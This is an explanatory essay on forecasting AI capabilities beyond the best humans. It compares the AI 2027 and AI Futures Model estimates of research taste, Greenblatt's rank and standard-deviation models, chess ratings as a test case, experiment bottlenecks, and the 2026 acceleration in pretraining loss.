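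Growth in computing power and the use of general models are probably the main real causes, because together they explain why machines reached human level on so many tests within about two years of each other. But they have not led to quick crossings on every task. Stanford HAI reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people, and that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

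## Human differences as a unit for forecasting AI beyond experts

Once a machine is better than everyone at a task, there are no higher human scores to compare it with. Some forecasters still measure it against people, using the gap between an ordinary expert and the best one as a unit. They describe a future AI system by how many of these gaps it is above the best person.

The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing people at all mental work in about a year.

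### Milestones measured in human gaps

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide that year into steps between four milestones. The last column shows how much faster they expect AI software to improve with each system's help than with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | Level | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best programmer at a leading AI company, but faster and cheaper | 5 |
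| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher there, but faster and cheaper | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Two gaps above the best researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Two gaps above the best professional at every mental task | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the company's median researcher and its best on a logarithmic scale, so one gap is a ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth k times the median researcher's, each further gap multiplies the value by k again. A superintelligent AI researcher is two gaps above the best person, so its work is worth k² times the best person's and k³ times the median researcher's.

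To estimate k, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how many times as fast research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25, or 3.25 counting only research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 3.25 for systems beyond the best researcher, because machines would already be doing the coding. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250.

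The same unit gives them a forecast in years. They assume that human researchers would need about ten years of work to build an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more to match the best. Total research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 over one gap. If every gap requires the same factor, the next two require 1.5², or 2.25:

15 × 2.25 − 15 ≈ 19 years

With AI doing the research 25 to 250 times as fast, those 19 years shrink to about four months. But if the first gap took ten years instead of five, each later gap would take twice as long as the one before, and the next two would take 60 years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

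The choice of median matters even more. They think the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

| Median researcher taken from | Best compared with median | Two gaps above the best |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company | 3.25 times | 11 times the best |
| The whole world, if 3 times worse | 10 times | 95 times the best |
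| The whole world, if 10 times worse | 33 times | over 1,000 times the best |

"Twice as far above the best as the best is above the median" can therefore mean a tenfold improvement or a thousandfold one. The group later tried to standardize the reference point in its definition of general superintelligence. The definition now compares the best human with what the median professional would be if everyone who took the SAT, a US university entrance test, had trained for the job. This makes professions more comparable, but nobody can observe that median.

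### The research-taste model

In December 2025 the group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which handles coding and research taste separately. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher 3.1 SDs higher, about one in a thousand, at 3.7. In between, taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

taste = 3.7^(SDs above the median / 3.1)

Each SD thus multiplies taste by about 1.5.

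| Researcher | SDs above the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Two SDs above the median | 2 | 2.3 |
| Best in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| One gap above the best | 6.2 | 14 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 9.3 | 51 |

Taste here means how much a researcher learns from each experiment. A researcher with a score of 51 learns as much from one experiment as the median researcher learns from 51. If the bell curve held that far out, fewer than one person in 10²⁰ would reach this level.

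The figure of 3.7 comes from a survey of 12 people. Their answers also suggested that an extra SD is worth about as much near the top as in the middle, which supports the curve's shape within the human range. But the answers are impressions of colleagues, not measurements of research.

AI's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs each time effective compute doubles. The forecasters estimated the rate from how quickly machines had crossed the human range on other tasks. The median settings give about 0.4 SDs per doubling, or 1.35 per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from the best researcher to a superintelligent one, 6.2 SDs higher, would take about 38,000 times as much effective compute.

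This rate is probably the weakest number in the model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland calls the growth of AI's research taste the most important influence on a fast intelligence explosion and says almost nobody has studied it publicly. Tests such as TasteVal have since begun to measure it. The rates from other tasks may not carry over to research taste, because a computer could check the results of most of those tasks.

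The model also caps taste, so the gains shrink as AI approaches an assumed limit of intelligence. The cap makes little difference near the human range, and there are no data on where to set it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in 2025 that the best possible taste is at least 1,000 times that of the best human.

### Does better taste make progress speed up?

In the model, better taste makes research more productive, which improves AI software. Better software raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much taste improves when software efficiency doubles, and how much research that doubling takes. With median settings, doubling efficiency raises taste by 0.248 doublings, or 19%, and requires the total research done so far to grow by 0.315 doublings, or 24%.

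Doubling taste therefore requires total research to grow by 0.315 / 0.248, or 1.27 doublings, which is a factor of 2.4. After each doubling, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much work. It therefore takes 2.4 / 2, or 1.2 times as long. In general, if taste rises by m doublings when efficiency doubles, and that requires β doublings of total research,

time for one doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

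In the newer model, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes about 21 months in the newer model and four months in AI 2027.

The forecasters also ran the model many times with different plausible settings. Doublings got faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027. A modest change in the survey's answer would be enough to reverse the median result, as this table shows with all other settings unchanged:

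| Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | Two gaps above the best, compared with the median | Time for each doubling of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16 | 76% longer than the last |
| 3.7 | 51 | 20% longer |
| 5.3 | 149 | About the same |
| 8 | 512 | 13% shorter |

Twelve people's answers could easily be off by the difference between 3.7 and 5.3. The question they answered is also hard to apply to a real company, where the best researchers already guide everyone else's work. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed this guidance captures half the benefit on a logarithmic scale, so raising everyone to the level of the best would speed up a real company by a factor of 2.5 instead of 6.25. The newer model averages the taste of everyone who still does research, which probably gives the best people too little influence at the start.

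Progress can be fast even when taste alone doesn't make it accelerate, because the full model also includes better coding and growing computing power. Lifland told AXRP that their median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten. The interview took place after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. By then Lifland's median date for superintelligence was about 2036, and Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland thought both might soon move their forecasts earlier again.

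### Rank or standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks how much better AI would get with each tenfold increase in effective compute once it has matched the best people. Greenblatt gives two possible answers, both assuming that part of the increase goes into running more and faster copies.

The first uses rank within a profession. Each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. For an AI that already ranks first, Greenblatt imagines extra Earths, each with the same number of people in the profession, so another 20-fold improvement makes the AI as good as the best person on 20 Earths.

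The second answer is a gain of 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a bell curve, the best person is just under 5 SDs above the median. The table starts from that person's level and converts each model's prediction into both units.

| Further increase in effective compute | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Best of 20 Earths (0.6 SDs above the best person) | Best of about 900 Earths (1.2 SDs) |
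| 100 times | Best of 400 Earths (1.1 SDs) | Best of about 3 million Earths (2.4 SDs) |
| 1,000 times | Best of 8,000 Earths (1.5 SDs) | Best of about 50 billion Earths (3.6 SDs) |

The two models diverge because each further step of 1.2 SDs along a bell curve makes a person rarer by a larger factor than the step before, while the factor in the rank model is always 20. Lower down, the rank model is the more optimistic one. Moving from 500,000th to 25,000th is a gain of about 1.6 SDs, compared with only 0.6 for moving from 20th to first.

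Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall but thinks the rank model may be more accurate close to the best humans, where machines have historically improved more slowly than the SD model predicts. Further above human level, Greenblatt thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. For example, Greenblatt estimates that the best Go program anyone could train with 10²⁵ calculations might have 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute needed to beat the best human. Under the rank model, the lower figure makes the program as good as the best player on 8,000 Earths, but Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths.

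That seems likely, but nobody knows how good such a player would be. Shin Jinseo needed only two stones to compete with KataGo, so the best player from a billion Earths might not be far behind today's programs in ordinary play. Greenblatt also expects human variation to stop at about 7 to 9 SDs above the median, because of physical limits on the brain. Beyond that, SDs no longer correspond to any possible person, though they might still describe how AI improves.

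### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's evidence comes from AI systems that were still within the human range, or only just above it.

| Comparison | Gain in SDs | Increase in effective compute | SDs per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, average of five exam results | 1.2 | 10 to 30 times | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| o1-preview to o1, and o1 to o3, on Codeforces | about 1 each | about 10 times each | about 1 |
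| AlphaGo Zero, from hour 15 to hour 40 of training | 1.9 | 2.7 times | about 4.5 |

The exam gains range from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. For o1 and o3, the tenfold increase refers only to reinforcement learning. The tenfold figure for the step from o1-preview to o1 is a guess. The same models also improved by about 1 SD at each step on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students.

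The Go result comes from a single training run, in which the program improved from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best. Comparing two points in one run can make progress look too fast, and a larger version of the program took longer to cover the same range. Greenblatt therefore lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 SDs, or perhaps 1 if the program is not allowed to look ahead when it chooses a move.

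An SD also means something different in each row, because school-leavers, contest programmers and Go players are very different groups. Greenblatt acknowledges this and describes the estimate of 1.2 as a bit above 1 with huge error bars.

The AI Futures Model's rate of 1.35 SDs is close to this, which is mildly reassuring, though both figures rely on how AI has moved through the human range on tests. With the model's other settings unchanged, each doubling of research speed starts to take less time than the one before when the rate reaches about 1.7 SDs per tenfold increase. The exam and programming results are below that rate and the Go results are above it, so Greenblatt's evidence doesn't show whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

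Greenblatt also suggests measuring the human gap by how long AI takes to cross it. If AI goes from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few in two years, five more years of progress at the same rate would cover another 2.5 gaps of the same size. This method avoids converting exam results into research ability and uses AI's rate of progress just before the forecast begins. But forecasters can use it only once AI is about as good as the best researchers, and they would have to correct for any speed-up in progress that AI had caused while crossing the gap.

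### Two gaps above the best chess player

Chess can serve as a test case for the definition of superintelligence, since machines already play it far better than people do. Elo ratings suit this test because they are already logarithmic.

| Who counts as the median player | Rating | Two gaps above the human record of 2882 |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 5646 |
| Average tournament player rated at least 1500 | 1969 | 4708 |
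| Professional | 2200 | 4246 |
| Player at the grandmaster threshold | 2500 | 3646 |

Stockfish's rating is about 3650, and estimates of perfect play run from about 3570 to 4000. Stockfish has just become superintelligent at chess compared with grandmasters, but no possible program could be superintelligent compared with any of the other groups, because the required rating is above every estimate of perfect play. Human and engine ratings don't line up exactly, but the error would have to be hundreds of points to change this.

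AI may be able to meet the definition in AI research, which has no equivalent of the limit that draws place on chess ratings. The definition is harder to meet if superintelligence requires the lead at every mental task. In forecasting, for example, chance may leave too little room for even one more gap. The AI Futures Model's definition is less strict and requires the lead only at "virtually all" such tasks.

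### Returns just above the best person

All these forecasts assume that the pattern between the median and the best human researchers continues well beyond the best. A superintelligent AI researcher would be 6.2 SDs above the best person, twice the range over which anyone has an opinion about the value of research taste. Greenblatt warns that returns could fall steeply just above the human range even if they show no sign of falling within it.

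Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the distribution of research taste seems heavy-tailed and doesn't flatten near the top, so it would be a coincidence if the best living person were exactly at the limit. They compare this to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By analogy, they suggest that the best possible human could be about as far above today's best researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary colleagues. They call this highly speculative.

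They also guess that a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about 10 times the research taste of today's best human. This is more than the bell curve in their group's later model implies. In that model, the best of a thousand researchers scores 3.7 and the best of a billion about 12.6, so a pool a million times larger produces someone only 3.4 times as good. A tenfold improvement would require a heavier tail, like the power law Lotka found for the number of papers scientists publish, but the data on scientists mostly fit the thinner lognormal tail better.

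Their strongest point is that the range of possible machines is much wider than the range of possible people. Developers can change a machine's size, learning method and basic design, while human brains share one design and must fit inside a skull. This is a good reason to expect some headroom in research taste. It doesn't show that the gap between the best human researcher and a superintelligent one is 14-fold, let alone a thousandfold.

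Returns could also rise past the level of the best human. When two researchers are about equally good, each finds ideas that the other would soon have found. The first system to surpass everyone might find many ideas that are easy for it but that no person could have found. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 fit this pattern, although people had already chosen the questions.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

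Even a brilliant AI researcher may have to wait for experiments to run. To account for this, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% for leading AI companies because their research uses more computing power. On that basis, they estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast would make progress only about 7 times as fast, because each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought.

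They treat taste differently, because a researcher who chooses better experiments gets more out of the same computing power. The AI Futures Model makes this explicit:

research effort = taste × experiments completed

Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research in the model only about 15 times, while five times the taste always gives five times the research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same idea to answer the objection that the slowest part of research must limit the overall pace. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and can't go faster, saving the other half would only double the pace. But choosing experiments that are ten times as useful would still make progress about ten times as fast.

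*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite assumption. Its formula for algorithmic progress is

rate of progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the current quality of the algorithms, E is the computing power available for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The formula contains no term for researchers, so better taste would change nothing. The paper defends this as plausible if computing power is the main bottleneck, and adds that it simplifies the analysis.

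Both assumptions seem too strong. The TasteVal results suggest that the choice of experiments matters even when computing time is fixed, but there is a limit to how much taste can multiply results. If one in 20 of the median researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, someone who never chose a bad experiment would find 20 times as many, and could do better only if each improvement was also larger. A score of 51 is therefore possible only if the median researcher wastes at least 50 experiments out of 51, or if the superintelligent researcher finds much bigger improvements.

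Good research taste may also become outdated. Researchers learn which ideas are promising from earlier experiments, and those lessons become less reliable as the field moves on to new methods. A fast-moving AI researcher would then need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its judgment accurate, so experiments would again be a partial bottleneck.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its forecast without treating research taste as a separate skill. So a forecast of when AI will automate research doesn't need differences between humans as a unit. METR notes that progress after that date could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

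### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Data from November 2026 show how quickly the trends behind these forecasts can change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare their progress.

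*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of these models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose by about 2% a year before the break and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

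The second line covers less than a year and only one company's models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and benefited from larger training runs and two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up and should level off.

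General measures of ability have not shown a similar jump. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, pointed out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models overall are not improving four times as fast.

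Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, pointed out that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain why loss broke its trend when broader indices did not.

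A fall in loss can't yet be converted into SDs of research taste. No one has shown how much a model's judgment improves when its loss falls by 0.1, and part of the loss is irreducible because nobody can predict a text perfectly. If the faster fall does reflect faster growth in effective compute, it would bring forward the dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt forecast. It would not change their estimates of how many SDs each tenfold increase adds, or show whether another SD above the best human is worth as much as one below.
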